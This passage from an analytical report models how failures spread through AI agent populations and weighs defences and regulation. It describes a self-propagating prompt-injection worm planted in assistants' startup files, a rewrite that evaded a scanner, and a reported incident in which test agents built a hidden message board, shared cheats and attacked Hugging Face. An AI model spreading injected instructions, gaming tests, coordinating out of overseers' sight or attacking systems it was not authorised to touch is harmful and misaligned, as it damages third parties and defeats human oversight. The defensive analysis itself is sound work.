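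The committed agents in this study only repeated a word, without using an exploit or passing on hidden instructions. The results are good evidence that position in the network matters for conventions of this kind, but the task is very simple and the four models are well behind current ones.

### Links that nobody designed

All of these calculations require the real contact matrix, but an operator may know only the intended one. In the audit that found a channel between two coding-agent runs, Wu and colleagues examined 14 public deployments for evaluating agents, drawn from 15 code repositories. Some default settings left channels between runs that were supposed to be separate, while others blocked them or gave each run its own copy of the data. In one scoring system, a later attempt could overwrite files from an earlier one.

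The audit found possible links, but a link belongs in the contact matrix only if agents actually read something through it. If 100 runs have no connection to one another, λ is zero and no failure can spread. If they all read and write one shared folder, the folder acts as a hub and λ is 10, assuming the folder is cleaned as often as the agents are. If cleaning the folder takes ten times as long, the threshold for β/g falls from 0.1 to about 0.03. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, most of the spreading came from assistants whose files were widely read, and an organisation chart would not have shown which assistants those were.

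### Why no layout is safest

A network is clustered if an agent's neighbours are also linked to one another, as in a close team. For example, 10,000 agents could be arranged in a circle, with each linked to the two nearest agents on either side. A second network could have the same number of agents, each with four random links. If we ignore cleaning, both networks have the same approximate threshold because their largest eigenvalue is 4, but failures spread through them very differently.

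Suppose first that one contact is enough to compromise an agent and every attempt succeeds. After five steps, a failure that started with one agent has reached 21 agents in the circle and up to 485 in the random network. Most attempts in the circle reach agents that another neighbour has already compromised. *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology*, a review, describes a stronger version of this effect in one class of highly clustered scale-free networks, which appear to keep a threshold even at infinite size, despite their hubs.

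Now suppose an agent fails only when two of its neighbours have failed, and that two agents next to each other fail first. In the circle, the next agent on either side is linked to both of them, so it fails too, and the failure spreads until all 10,000 agents have failed. In the random network, the chance that the first two agents share a neighbour is less than one in a thousand, so the failure almost always stops at two.

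If the agents are divided into close teams with a single link between one team and the next, a failure that needs only one failed contact to spread can cross every link. A failure that needs two failed contacts takes over the team where it started and goes no further, because no agent in the next team has two failed neighbours. Adding a second link from the failed team to the agent already linked to it, perhaps as a backup, would let the failure through.

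An operator therefore has to know what kind of failure to expect. Among Vaid's coding agents, one accepted cheat was usually enough for cheating to spread, so clustering would probably slow it. A false belief that agents accept only when several colleagues repeat it would spread more easily through the same close teams than through a random network.

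## Which technical measures end an outbreak, and which only slow or shrink it?

Besides changing the layout of a network, an operator can fight an outbreak by cutting the number of messages, making agents less willing to adopt bad material, removing compromised agents faster, making some agents fully resistant, or stopping agents from carrying material over between sessions. Wu and colleagues sort their proposed defences by the quantity each changes, though they did not test them on an outbreak. The next table does the same for the running example (b = 0.4 and g = 0.1 per hour).

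| Measure | R0 | Early growth per hour | Resting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.30 | 75% |
| A tenth as many first cases | 4 | 0.30 | 75% |
| Half as many contacts, or half the uptake | 2 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Removal twice as fast | 2 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Half of the agents fully resistant | 2 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 80% of the agents fully resistant | 0.8 | −0.02 | 0% |
| Nothing persists after a session (two hours on average) | 0.67 | −0.20 | 0% |

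Halving b and doubling g both lower the resting level to 50%, but halving b slows the outbreak more. The early growth rate is b − g, so halving b cuts it to 0.1 per hour, while doubling g cuts it to 0.2. An outbreak that starts with one agent in a population of a million takes about 131 hours to reach 250,000 agents with b halved, and 66 hours with g doubled. If a team expects to have a patch within a week, the extra time matters more than the resting level.

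Cutting contacts between agents ends an outbreak only if the cut lasts until every agent is clean. If the operator stops all messages for 15 hours while cleaning continues as usual, the compromised share falls from 75% to 17%, then climbs back once messages resume. Ending the outbreak this way would take five or six days without messages.

The operator also has to check that cutting a connection has worked. Wu and colleagues suggest writing a random marker in one run and trying to read it from another. In their own test of this kind, turning off the receiving container's network blocked the transfer, and the container could still do its local work. Checking the sender's identity does not replace this test, because a compromised agent may have a valid identity.

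### How many agents have to be resistant?

If a share v of agents can't catch the failure, only 1 − v of a compromised agent's attempts can succeed even at the start, so R0 falls to R0·(1 − v). This is below one when

v > 1 − 1/R0

An outbreak ends if more than 75% of agents are resistant when R0 = 4, or more than 90% when R0 = 10. The non-resistant agents are then also safe from a large outbreak, because a compromised agent meets too few of them to keep the outbreak going before someone cleans it.

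Below that share, resistance still shrinks the outbreak. The resting level is 1 − v − g/b. If g/b is 0.25 and half of the agents are resistant, 25% of all agents are compromised, which is half of the agents that aren't resistant. Halving b instead gives the same R0 but twice the resting level, because every agent can still catch the failure.

Resistance is often partial. A filter that blocks 70% of successful attempts, installed on every agent, lowers R0 from 4 to 1.2, which leaves 17% of agents compromised. The same filter ends the outbreak if the operator also doubles the removal rate. Screening what agents save to memory and marking cheats as rejected both work this way.

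The rule assumes random mixing. In the earlier team of one hub and 99 spokes, making the hub resistant is enough to end the outbreak, because the spokes contact only the hub. If the hub stays vulnerable, at least 75 spokes must be resistant before the eigenvalue threshold guarantees that the outbreak ends.

Operators may be able to make a population resistant by switching models. In the chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues ran, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the planted instructions even when they were in its own identity file. It deleted them and warned the other agent. By the rule, a population would be protected against those messages if enough of its agents ran on that model, but those agents would also share any weaknesses the model has.

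### AgentWorm's attack and its projection

*AgentWorm* compares several real controls against the same attack. The attack targeted OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI assistants with more than 40,000 active copies. On a closed network, the researchers ran 50 trials of each combination of five language models, three delivery routes and three planted actions. The attack succeeded in a trial if the assistant saved the planted text in a file that it loads at every start, carried out the action after a restart, and passed the text on.

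| Model | Success rate | New compromises per cycle with five peers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 2.0 |
| GLM-5 | 56% | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 3.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84% | 4.2 |

The success rate also depended on the delivery route. It was 82% for add-on packages from a shared marketplace, 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Blocking messages from strangers would therefore leave the most effective route open.

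Repeated attempts also helped the attacker. Each trial allowed up to three, and the first compromised Kimi-K2.5 in only 22% of trials. Limiting each contact to one attempt would therefore cut new compromises per cycle for Kimi-K2.5 from 2.0 to 1.1.

No assistant removed the planted text by itself. The text was still there after five restarts in all 90 runs that tested this, so g depends entirely on people or other software.

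The projection for 40,000 assistants uses the two-state model with five peers per cycle. If operators clean 5% of compromised assistants per cycle, the compromised share settles at 95% to 97%, depending on the language model. At 50% per cycle, it settles at 37% to 58%. Real spread would probably be slower, because real channels carry other messages and people might notice odd requests. But the projection also leaves out assistants that pass the text on without carrying out the planted action. With Kimi-K2.5, assistants passed the text on in 55% of trials, while only 40% of trials count as successes.

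### Can cleaning alone end the outbreak?

By *AgentWorm*'s own formula, its claim that cleaning alone can't be enough fails once operators clean more than about 67% (Kimi-K2.5) to 81% (MiniMax-M2.5) of compromised assistants per cycle. To derive these figures, let k be the number of peers per cycle, ASR the attack success rate, and γ the share of compromised assistants that operators clean per cycle. The projection converts these to continuous rates:

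b = ln(1 + k·ASR) and g = −ln(1 − γ)

Setting g equal to b gives

γ = 1 − 1/(1 + k·ASR)

The threshold depends on what happens within a cycle. The formula fits a cycle in which each compromised assistant reaches its peers once, and operators then clean the same share of old and new cases. Other assumptions give different answers:

| Assumption about each cycle | Cleaning needed, Kimi-K2.5 | Cleaning needed, MiniMax-M2.5 |
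|---|---|---|
| Spread first, then a sweep that covers old and new cases | 67% | 81% |
| Continuous spread and cleaning, with new cases spreading at once | 86% | 98.5% |
| A sweep that covers only cases from before the cycle | Impossible | Impossible |

In the last row, even perfect cleaning fails, because each case leaves at least two new ones behind before the sweep removes it. Cleaning therefore can't end an outbreak if the sweep always works from an old list, but it can in other cases.

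The projection measures time in cycles, and by its formula the outbreak ends if assistants stay compromised for less than 0.91 cycles on average with Kimi-K2.5, or 0.61 cycles with MiniMax-M2.5. If a cycle lasts a day, these limits are 22 and 15 hours, which a good security team might meet. If it lasts ten minutes, they are nine and six minutes, and only automatic removal would be fast enough.

Cleaning compromised assistants and cutting contacts work much better together. At the average success rate of 63%, if half of the compromised assistants are cleaned per cycle, cutting each assistant's contacts from five peers per cycle to two lowers the long-run share of compromised assistants from 51% to 15%, and cutting them to one ends the outbreak. If only 5% are cleaned per cycle, even one contact per cycle leaves about 90% of assistants compromised. To end the outbreak at that cleaning rate,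 each assistant would have to contact a peer less than once every 12 cycles.

### Warnings, command limits and isolation

Security instructions like those operators already give their assistants made the attack succeed less often. Without them, it succeeded in 65% of trials on four of the models. General advice to be careful lowered this to 55%, and telling assistants to treat outside content as information rather than instructions lowered it to 53%. The strictest version also told them never to change their own configuration files at someone else's request, and lowered the rate to 37%.

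That is a large drop for one assistant, but the warning has little effect on the projected population unless operators clean quickly. With five peers and 5% cleaning, the resting level falls only from 96.5% to 95%. With 50% cleaning, it falls from 52% to 34%.

The warning often failed because it sat in the same file as the planted text, so the model gave both the same authority and tended to follow whichever gave more specific steps. But a short warning stopped almost all spread in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because their messages had to persuade an agent to pass on an idea, while *AgentWorm* could also spread through what looked like the routine installation of an add-on. That route still succeeded half the time under the strictest warning.

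A scanner has a similar weakness. Hermes Agent, a competing platform, scans add-ons against more than 65 rules and blocked the original attack every time. After the researchers rewrote the attack to pass the scanner, it succeeded in 57% of trials.

Controls outside the language model gave clearer results:

| Control | Saved the planted text | Carried out the action | Passed the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
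| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limits on which commands an assistant can run | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Isolation in a disposable container | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Command limits prevented the planted actions, but the assistants could still write to their files and send messages, so they carried the text without acting on it. At these rates and with 5% cleaning, about 97% of assistants would end up carrying the text with or without the limits. The limits could also lower the cleaning rate, g, because a monitor that looks for harmful commands would find none. If the limits were later relaxed, every assistant carrying the text could become harmful at once.

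Isolation confines an assistant's tools to a temporary container that the platform discards when the session ends. Changes to the configuration file never reach the real copy, so the planted text doesn't survive a restart, whatever the model does. Isolation was the only built-in control that broke the cycle, and none of the public configurations the researchers examined had it enabled.

The zero in the last column covers only fresh conversations started after the attack, because that is where the test checked whether assistants passed the text on. An assistant could still forward the text during the session in which it received it. With isolation, an assistant therefore stays compromised for at most one session. With b = 0.4 per hour, two-hour sessions would keep R0 below one even without other cleaning, but three-hour sessions would not. Isolation also doesn't clean files on a shared drive,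 and it discards changes that the user wanted to keep.

### Cures that spread

A defender can release a cure that passes from agent to agent, rather than cleaning every agent, like the patches that machines share in Shakkottai and Srikant's worm model. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for the simulated world of *Agent Smith*, in which pairs of agents exchange images. When one of the few agents the defender controls detects that an image has led to harmful output, it makes a harmless image that other agents are even more likely to pick from their albums than the doctored one. The harmless image then spreads the same way the doctored one did.

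Let ε be the chance that a cured agent converts a compromised one when it sends an image, and η the chance of the reverse. Once every agent is either cured or compromised, the cured share c changes by

dc/dt = ½(ε − η)·c(1 − c)

per round. The cure takes over if ε > η, however few agents have it at first. With invented values of ε = 0.6 and η = 0.2, it grows from 5% to 95% of the population in about 29 rounds. The proof assumes that agents never forget either image, which favours the cure, because real agents lose their protection when it drops out of the album.

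In tests of the cure with 128 agents, four of them under the defender's control, the share of agents misbehaving peaked at 55% to 78% and fell to 3% or less by round 50. Without the cure, the share was still above 93% at round 50. The cure ended the outbreak but didn't protect most agents from it, since 84% to 92% had misbehaved at least once by round 32. When an attacker used the cure to design a new doctored image, a second outbreak followed, with a lower peak.

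*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) states a stricter condition, that the cure must also convert compromised agents faster than the doctored image converts clean ones. In the model without forgetting, the cure can still eventually end the outbreak without meeting this condition, but a faster cure keeps the peak lower.

Their main objection is that the cure works by making agents alike. Agents keep choosing the same harmless image, and some still have the doctored one in their albums. The images chosen in populations with the cure were on average 69% to 78% as varied as those in a healthy population.

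In their alternative, each agent checks itself before every round by simulating conversations between four different personas. If all the personas pick the same image and say much the same thing, the agent treats itself as compromised and either deletes its newest image or searches the album by repeatedly dividing it in half.

In the main tests, at most 5.5% of agents were ever compromised, whereas with the spreading cure it was often close to 100%. Variety stayed at the healthy level on the main model but fell to 81% on another. The checks doubled the running time and wrongly flagged 6.8% of healthy agents. Cleaning an agent's album removed 97.7% of the doctored images, but also about a fifth of the harmless ones.

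In most of these tests, the agents deleted the planted images before the first exchange, so the results are mainly evidence of good detection, and weaker evidence on whether the checks can stop an outbreak already under way. A separate test on 800 agents, 70% of them already compromised, gives better evidence on that question. The checks found 88% to 100% of the compromised agents, depending on the attack. A compromised agent here causes at most half a new case per round, so at 88% detection the number of cases should fall about fivefold each round, as long as the same agents don't escape every check.

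The self-check has to run on every agent, whereas the cure needed only 3% of them. The self-check also relies on the attack making agents repetitive, so it would probably miss a false approval rule that changes one decision in a hundred.

### What defences cost in cooperation

Agents that distrust messages may also turn down reasonable requests. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this with seven agents running a simulated chemistry laboratory. An attacker sent one agent instructions that would cause an explosion if they reached the agent in charge of the robot. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents unusual but harmless requests.

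The defences tested were ordinary safety instructions and "vaccines", which are false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. The active versions of both also encourage agents to warn others.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Instructions to refuse | 87% | 52% |
| Instructions to refuse and warn others | 88% | 61% |
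| Memory of refusing | 83% | 88% |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90% | 88% |

The instructions roughly halved the number of explosions, but they also raised the share of harmless requests that agents refused from one in eight to about four or five in ten. The active instructions reduced one GPT-4o version's acceptance of harmless requests from 92% to 17%. On average, the vaccines did not make agents refuse more harmless requests. The difference may be that the vaccines gave agents an example of what a malicious message looks like, while the general instructions made them suspicious of anything odd.

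The models in this study range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, so the percentages are out of date. Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, and the attacks were simple. Measuring cooperation as well as explosions is still useful, because the instructions would have looked almost as good as the best vaccine if the test had counted only explosions.

More recent work suggests that the trade-off isn't fixed. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compares 13 ways of organising agents for work in browsers, on desktops and on code. According to a summary of the results, security did not correlate with performance. The safest layout in one environment was the riskiest in another, so an operator can't simply copy a safe design from another environment. The tests gave harmful requests to a whole team and did not examine failures that spread between agents.

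### Resetting a population that is stuck

All the measures so far are for failures that can spread through a single contact. When agents instead follow the majority, restoring the old settings may not restore the old state. De Marzo and colleagues found that a group kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents had left.

To get such a population out, an operator has to push it back across the unstable equilibrium. In the earlier model of complex contagion (b = 0.4 and g = 0.075 per hour), which settles with 75% of a million agents compromised and tips at 25%, that means resetting just over 500,000 agents at once. Resetting them gradually takes more work, because their compromised peers win some of them back:

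| Extra removal rate per hour | Time to reach the tipping point | Resets beyond ordinary cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | None | 500,000 |
| 0.075 | 19 hours | 650,000 |
| 0.03 | 4.5 days | 1.5 million |
| 0.02 | Never | No number is enough |

At the lowest rate, the compromised share stops falling at 61%. The operator would keep resetting about 12,000 extra agents an hour without reducing the share further, and it would return to 75% once the extra resets stopped.

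Pausing all messages stops new compromises, so ordinary cleaning alone takes the population from 75% compromised to the tipping point in about 15 hours, without extra resets. In the running example, where one contact can be enough to compromise an agent, a pause of that length only postponed the outbreak.

The operator can also move the tipping point. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) models agents that adopt the answer with the most support among their peers, weighted by confidence. Let μ be the share of wrong agents that agree on the same wrong answer, and r the confidence of wrong agents relative to correct ones. The population moves towards the correct answer only if the share of agents that have it is greater than

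p* = μr/(1 + μr)

If all the wrong agents agree and are as confident as the correct ones, p* is 50%. If only half of them share the same wrong answer, p* falls to 33%, and a much smaller reset is enough. Mixing different language models could lower p* this way, since they are less likely to make the same mistake. But in tests on two sets of questions, groups that mixed three models were still less accurate than their best member.

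By the same formula, a reset can't work if the share of agents that would answer correctly on their own is below p*. A reset agent goes back to the answer it would give without its peers, which may be wrong. If 40% of agents would answer correctly on their own and p* is 50%, even resetting the whole population at once leaves it below the tipping point, and it returns to the wrong answer. The operator would first have to give the agents better evidence or bring p* below 40%.

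## How do rules and incentives change where the population settles?

With R0 = 4, an outbreak ends once more than 75% of agents are fully resistant, but usually nobody controls the whole population. Many companies and individuals run agents that read one another's messages and files. Each pays for its own protection, but part of the benefit goes to the others, because their agents then encounter fewer compromised ones.

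### Where voluntary protection stops

Suppose each of the million agents in the running example (b = 0.4 and g = 0.1 per hour) has a different operator. Let f be the price of full protection as a share of what an operator would lose if its agent were compromised all the time. When a share v of agents is protected, the failure settles at 1 − v − g/b. All of these cases are among the unprotected agents, so an unprotected agent is compromised for this share of the time:

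1 − 1/(R0(1 − v))

Protection is worth buying if this risk is greater than f. Operators therefore go on buying it until the two are equal, which happens at

v = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − f))

| Price of protection, f | Agents protected | Agents compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 1% |
| 20% | 69% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 75% |

When protection costs 20% of the loss from a compromise, operators protect 69% of agents, and about 6% of all agents stay compromised. This equilibrium is stable because if operators protected more agents, the risk to the rest would drop below 20% and some operators would stop paying. Even when protection is very cheap, the share of agents protected stays slightly below 75%, because the risk to an unprotected agent approaches zero near that level.

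While fewer than 75% of agents are protected, each additional protected agent reduces the number of compromised agents by one. At the voluntary equilibrium, only a fifth of that reduction comes from the lower risk to the buyer's own agent, and the other four fifths benefits other operators. A single company running all the agents would get the whole benefit, so it would protect 75% of them. Averaged over all agents, this protection would cost 15% of the loss from one compromised agent, compared with 20% for protection and remaining losses together at the voluntary equilibrium.

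Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003) reached the same conclusion about people by combining game theory with an epidemic model. In their model, voluntary smallpox vaccination was unlikely to reach the level that is best for the group, and the shortfall substantially increased expected deaths after an attack with the virus.

The calculation assumes that operators know the risk and have time to respond to it. Before the first outbreak the risk from the failure is zero, so an operator who looks only at current risk buys nothing. The outbreak then reaches half the population in 47 hours, which is probably too fast for most operators to react.

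### When everyone protects or nobody does

Protection can also be worth less when others go without it. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, studied this problem for airlines, whose own baggage checks don't protect them from a bag that another airline failed to check. They found that, for a wide range of costs and risks, identical firms have two equilibria, one where all invest in protection and one where none do.

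In a hypothetical example, eleven companies have agents that exchange files. Each company can buy a filter that blocks harmful material from the web but not from partners' files. A company without the filter has a 50% chance each year of being compromised from the web. Every company, with or without the filter, also faces an independent 10% chance of being compromised through each partner that lacks it. A second compromise does no further damage, and the filter costs 40% of the loss from a compromise.

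If all ten partners have the filter, a company that buys it removes a 50% risk of loss, so the filter is worth the price. If none of them has it, there is a 65% chance that at least one partner will compromise the company anyway. The filter then prevents the loss only 17% of the time, and the company is better off without it.

The tipping point is eight companies. If a subsidy persuades eight to buy the filter, the other three gain by buying it too, and all eleven will keep it after the subsidy ends. Heal and Kunreuther show in *Interdependent Security: A General Model* that the smallest group able to tip everyone else is also the cheapest to subsidize.

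In the first example, protection would fall back to 69% after a temporary subsidy ended. The two examples differ in what the protection blocks. Isolation that discards planted text from any source fits the first, and a filter that checks only web pages fits the second.

### Subsidies, liability, mandates and defaults

The next table applies several rules to the first example, with protection at 20% of the loss. Every figure in it is modelled.

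| Rule | Agents protected | Agents compromised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 6% |
| Subsidy for half of the price | 72% | 3% |
| Fine equal to the loss of each agent directly compromised | 72% | 3% |
| The same sum, paid to the victims as damages | 69% | 6% |
| Mandate covering 60% of agents | 69% | 6% |
| Mandate covering 80% of agents | 80% | 0% |
| Protection on by default, and 20% switch it off | 80% | 0% |

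The subsidy is poor value because about 95% of the money goes to operators who would have bought protection without it. Reaching 75% would take a subsidy that covers the full price.

Damages have no effect here because, at equilibrium, each compromised agent compromises one other on average, so an unprotected operator can expect to receive as much in damages as it pays. A fine doubles the cost of being compromised because the money doesn't go to the operators who were harmed, but someone has to trace which agent compromised which.

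Liability works better for harm to outsiders. If half the loss falls on customers, protection costs an operator 40% of its own loss, and voluntary protection stops at 58%, with 17% of agents compromised. Making operators pay for customers' losses brings protection back up to 69% and the share of compromised agents back down to 6%.

A mandate covering 60% of agents fails because it lowers the risk for everyone else, so operators outside the mandate buy less protection until the total is back at 69%. A mandate that covers only large companies could therefore have high compliance and change very little.

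A default relies on operators leaving the setting alone. If they recalculated the costs and benefits, they would switch protection off until only 69% had it. *AgentWorm* provides some real-world evidence on whether operators leave defaults alone. It collected public configuration files for the OpenClaw assistant platform from GitHub in April 2026, found 104 files in 88 repositories, and could analyse 82.

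| Control | All 82 files | 36 users' backup files | 14 active deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation in a disposable container | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limits on commands | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Login at the gateway | 51 | 29 | 2 |

None of the files had enabled isolation, the only built-in control that stopped the attack from taking hold. Many operators had clearly thought about security, because 51 files required a login. But a login only controls who can contact the assistant, and the attack arrives in a session that is already logged in.

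If the 82 published settings files were a random sample of the more than 40,000 active copies of OpenClaw, the true share with isolation would be at most about 4%, far below 75%. Published settings may not be typical, though. The survey also shows only that few people turn on isolation when it is optional, and doesn't measure how many would leave it on if it were on by default, as *AgentWorm* recommends.

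Some operators would switch isolation off if it got in their way. *AgentWorm* cites 14 public reports of failures in OpenClaw's system for approving commands, including one from an operator who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then downgraded. A faulty launch could do lasting damage. In a model of vaccine scares, Bauch and Earn (2004) found that earlier levels of vaccination are hard to restore even after fear of the vaccine greatly diminishes. If operators behave the same way, it would be better to fix the worst inconveniences before making isolation the default.

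### Reports that arrive after the outbreak

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the largest and most capable ones) to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours can start when the developer determines that such an incident has occurred, which may be long after the first compromise.

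In the running example, the outbreak has already settled at 75% by 72 hours after the first compromise. A report at 72 hours would arrive before 1% of a million agents are compromised only if the outbreak took at least about five and a half hours to double. For a report at 15 days, the doubling time would have to be at least about 27 hours.

Many cascades might go unreported. Both laws require reports from developers, not from the companies that use their models. The law firm Fisher Phillips gives loss of control and malicious misuse as examples of incidents that qualify under SB 53. A false approval rule that spreads through a company's purchasing agents would probably not qualify.

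Late reports can still help populations that the failure hasn't reached. If the same weakness would reach another company's agents ten days later, a report within 72 hours leaves a week to patch them, but a report after 15 days comes too late. That company also has to hear about the weakness. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, California's emergency office, offers a confidential portal for reports. The state can pass reports to the federal government and state agencies, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to the section of law reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. Anonymised annual summaries, due to begin by January 2027, will be too slow to serve as warnings.

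Reports could also improve estimates of b and g if they contained the right data. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, New York's reporting form must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. An analyst would also need to know how many agents were compromised at several points in time, how long each stayed compromised and where each picked up the failure. Regulators could ask for this without adding much work, since a developer investigating a cascade would want the same information.

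### Powers to halt agents

Operators can stop their own agents much faster than they can file a report. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks model jobs across the company's research infrastructure and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that the system refuses a stopped job's next request to the model and that stored permissions cause the delay. Customer services have separate shutdown procedures, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to agents that customers run.

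A compromised agent in the running example compromises only 0.004 others in 35 seconds, so nearly all of the spread would happen before the decision to stop it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If monitors noticed every compromise immediately, stopping each agent an hour after it was compromised would give an R0 of 0.4.

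An incident in September shows how such a process can fail. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown didn't work. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it. The incident involved one research model and no known cascade. But if every compromise in the running example lasted that long, R0 would be 1.1, just above the threshold.

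Automatic halts also stop healthy agents. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags each agent once per 1,000 hours. In a population of a million, that is 1,000 false alarms an hour. If each false alarm stops the flagged agent for an hour, the population loses 0.1% of its work. A rule that stopped every agent after any alarm would keep the whole population switched off.

A rule could instead halt the whole population only when the number of alarms is unusually high. If false alarms are independent, their hourly total rarely strays far from 1,000, and a threshold of 1,160 would cause a false halt less than once a century. After about 25 hours, an outbreak would have compromised around 1,600 agents and would be adding the 160 alarms per hour needed to reach the threshold. Halting then would be early enough to prevent most of the harm. However, a single model update could make thousands of healthy agents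 look suspicious at once and trigger an unnecessary halt of the whole population.

Other drawbacks are easier to observe. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Control Room also stops output if it breaks down itself. This prevents an agent from escaping control by disabling Control Room, but it means that a fault in the safety system causes an outage. Restarting a large population at once could cause a surge that overloads a model server.

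### Should protection be mandatory?

The model is a good argument for a mandate that covers enough agents to reach the threshold, because voluntary protection stops short of it. A mandate can also be in place before an outbreak that moves too fast for operators to react. The case is stronger when customers bear much of the loss, because operators then have less reason to pay for protection.

Competition may weaken voluntary protection further. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten bring home the catch. Bariach and Law argue for working on agents' shared incentives as seriously as on the behaviour of individual models. The story illustrates a possible mechanism but does not measure how much business a careful operator would lose.

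However, requiring every agent to be protected can cost as much as the problem it solves. In the first example, protecting all agents costs 20% of the loss from a compromise per agent, which equals the combined cost of protection and compromises at the voluntary equilibrium. Protecting only a little over 75% of agents would reduce the total cost, but a regulator can't set the right level without knowing R0. At an R0 of 1.5, protecting 33% would be enough. Harm to outsiders would strengthen the case for the wider mandate.

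A regulator could also mandate the wrong control. If a rule had required logins, 62% of the surveyed OpenClaw files would already have complied, and their assistants would have remained just as easy to compromise. California has mostly avoided this risk by not choosing controls. An earlier draft of SB 53 required developers to explain how they manage risks but not to meet any particular standard, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Some US lawmakers want to go further on halt powers, and in August 2026 they were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

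Kunreuther and Heal favour a mix of regulation, insurance and outside inspections that tips firms towards protection at a reasonable cost, according to Wharton Magazine. This approach suits problems with two equilibria, where the pressure can be temporary. The pressure has to be permanent when operators can rely on others' protection, as in the running example.

On platforms like OpenClaw, turning isolation on by default looks like a better first step than mandating it. A default reaches small operators that a mandate might exempt, and people who need the old behaviour can still switch isolation off. The platform could also count how many do. If they switched it off for more than a quarter of agents in a population with an R0 of 4, the case for a mandate would be much stronger.

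## Have such cascades happened in real deployments, and could one be seen coming?

To set the right level of protection, a regulator needs an R0 measured from agents in real deployments, which laboratory experiments can't provide. The best-documented candidate for a real cascade is the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Behaviour clearly passed between agents during the incident, but a shared cause also explains much of what happened.

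### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in a shared package repository asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and by late May an internal team had seen an agent using this improvised message board. An alert on 27 June led responders to the board again, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July heavy traffic brought the repository down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

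OpenAI then gave staff from two outside groups, the evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, access to about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how an agent with an impossible task started a new board on 8 July with a request for help. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, mostly about ways to cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to find out how the scoring worked.

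Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, about two and a half days after they had entered its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, draws on a log of more than 17,000 events and attributes the events to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The log recorded what the agents did to Hugging Face, but the message board was on OpenAI's side, so Hugging Face had little chance of telling a cascade from a single well-organised attacker.

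OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended and 11 days after the new board's first message. Detection took almost ten weeks from the first note in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be right, though an incident is easier to catch once it has been studied. Better monitoring alone would not have been enough, because people at OpenAI had seen the board at least twice and let the work continue.

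### What passed between the agents?

Agents found the board in large part for the same reason. Those that couldn't make progress on their tasks started probing the repository, where they found one another. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other.

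They also shared a training history. The model behind most of the activity had trained while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. In July, agents set up a smaller board about five hours before the main one, but the main board's founder didn't know about it. When others began to post, the founder wrongly concluded that they had all discovered messaging at the same time, although its own message had prompted them.

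The case for transmission is much stronger for the attack itself. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of one agent posting a working way in. The impossible tasks and the training were the same as the day before, so neither can explain the jump. The transcripts also show individual agents changing their minds. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents read the same board and declined to take part.

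However, the attack spread more like a broadcast than a chain. Hundreds of agents read the same few posts, so a handful of agents recruited most of the others. This matters for prediction because a broadcast stops growing once it has reached all its readers, even if each reader is very easy to persuade.

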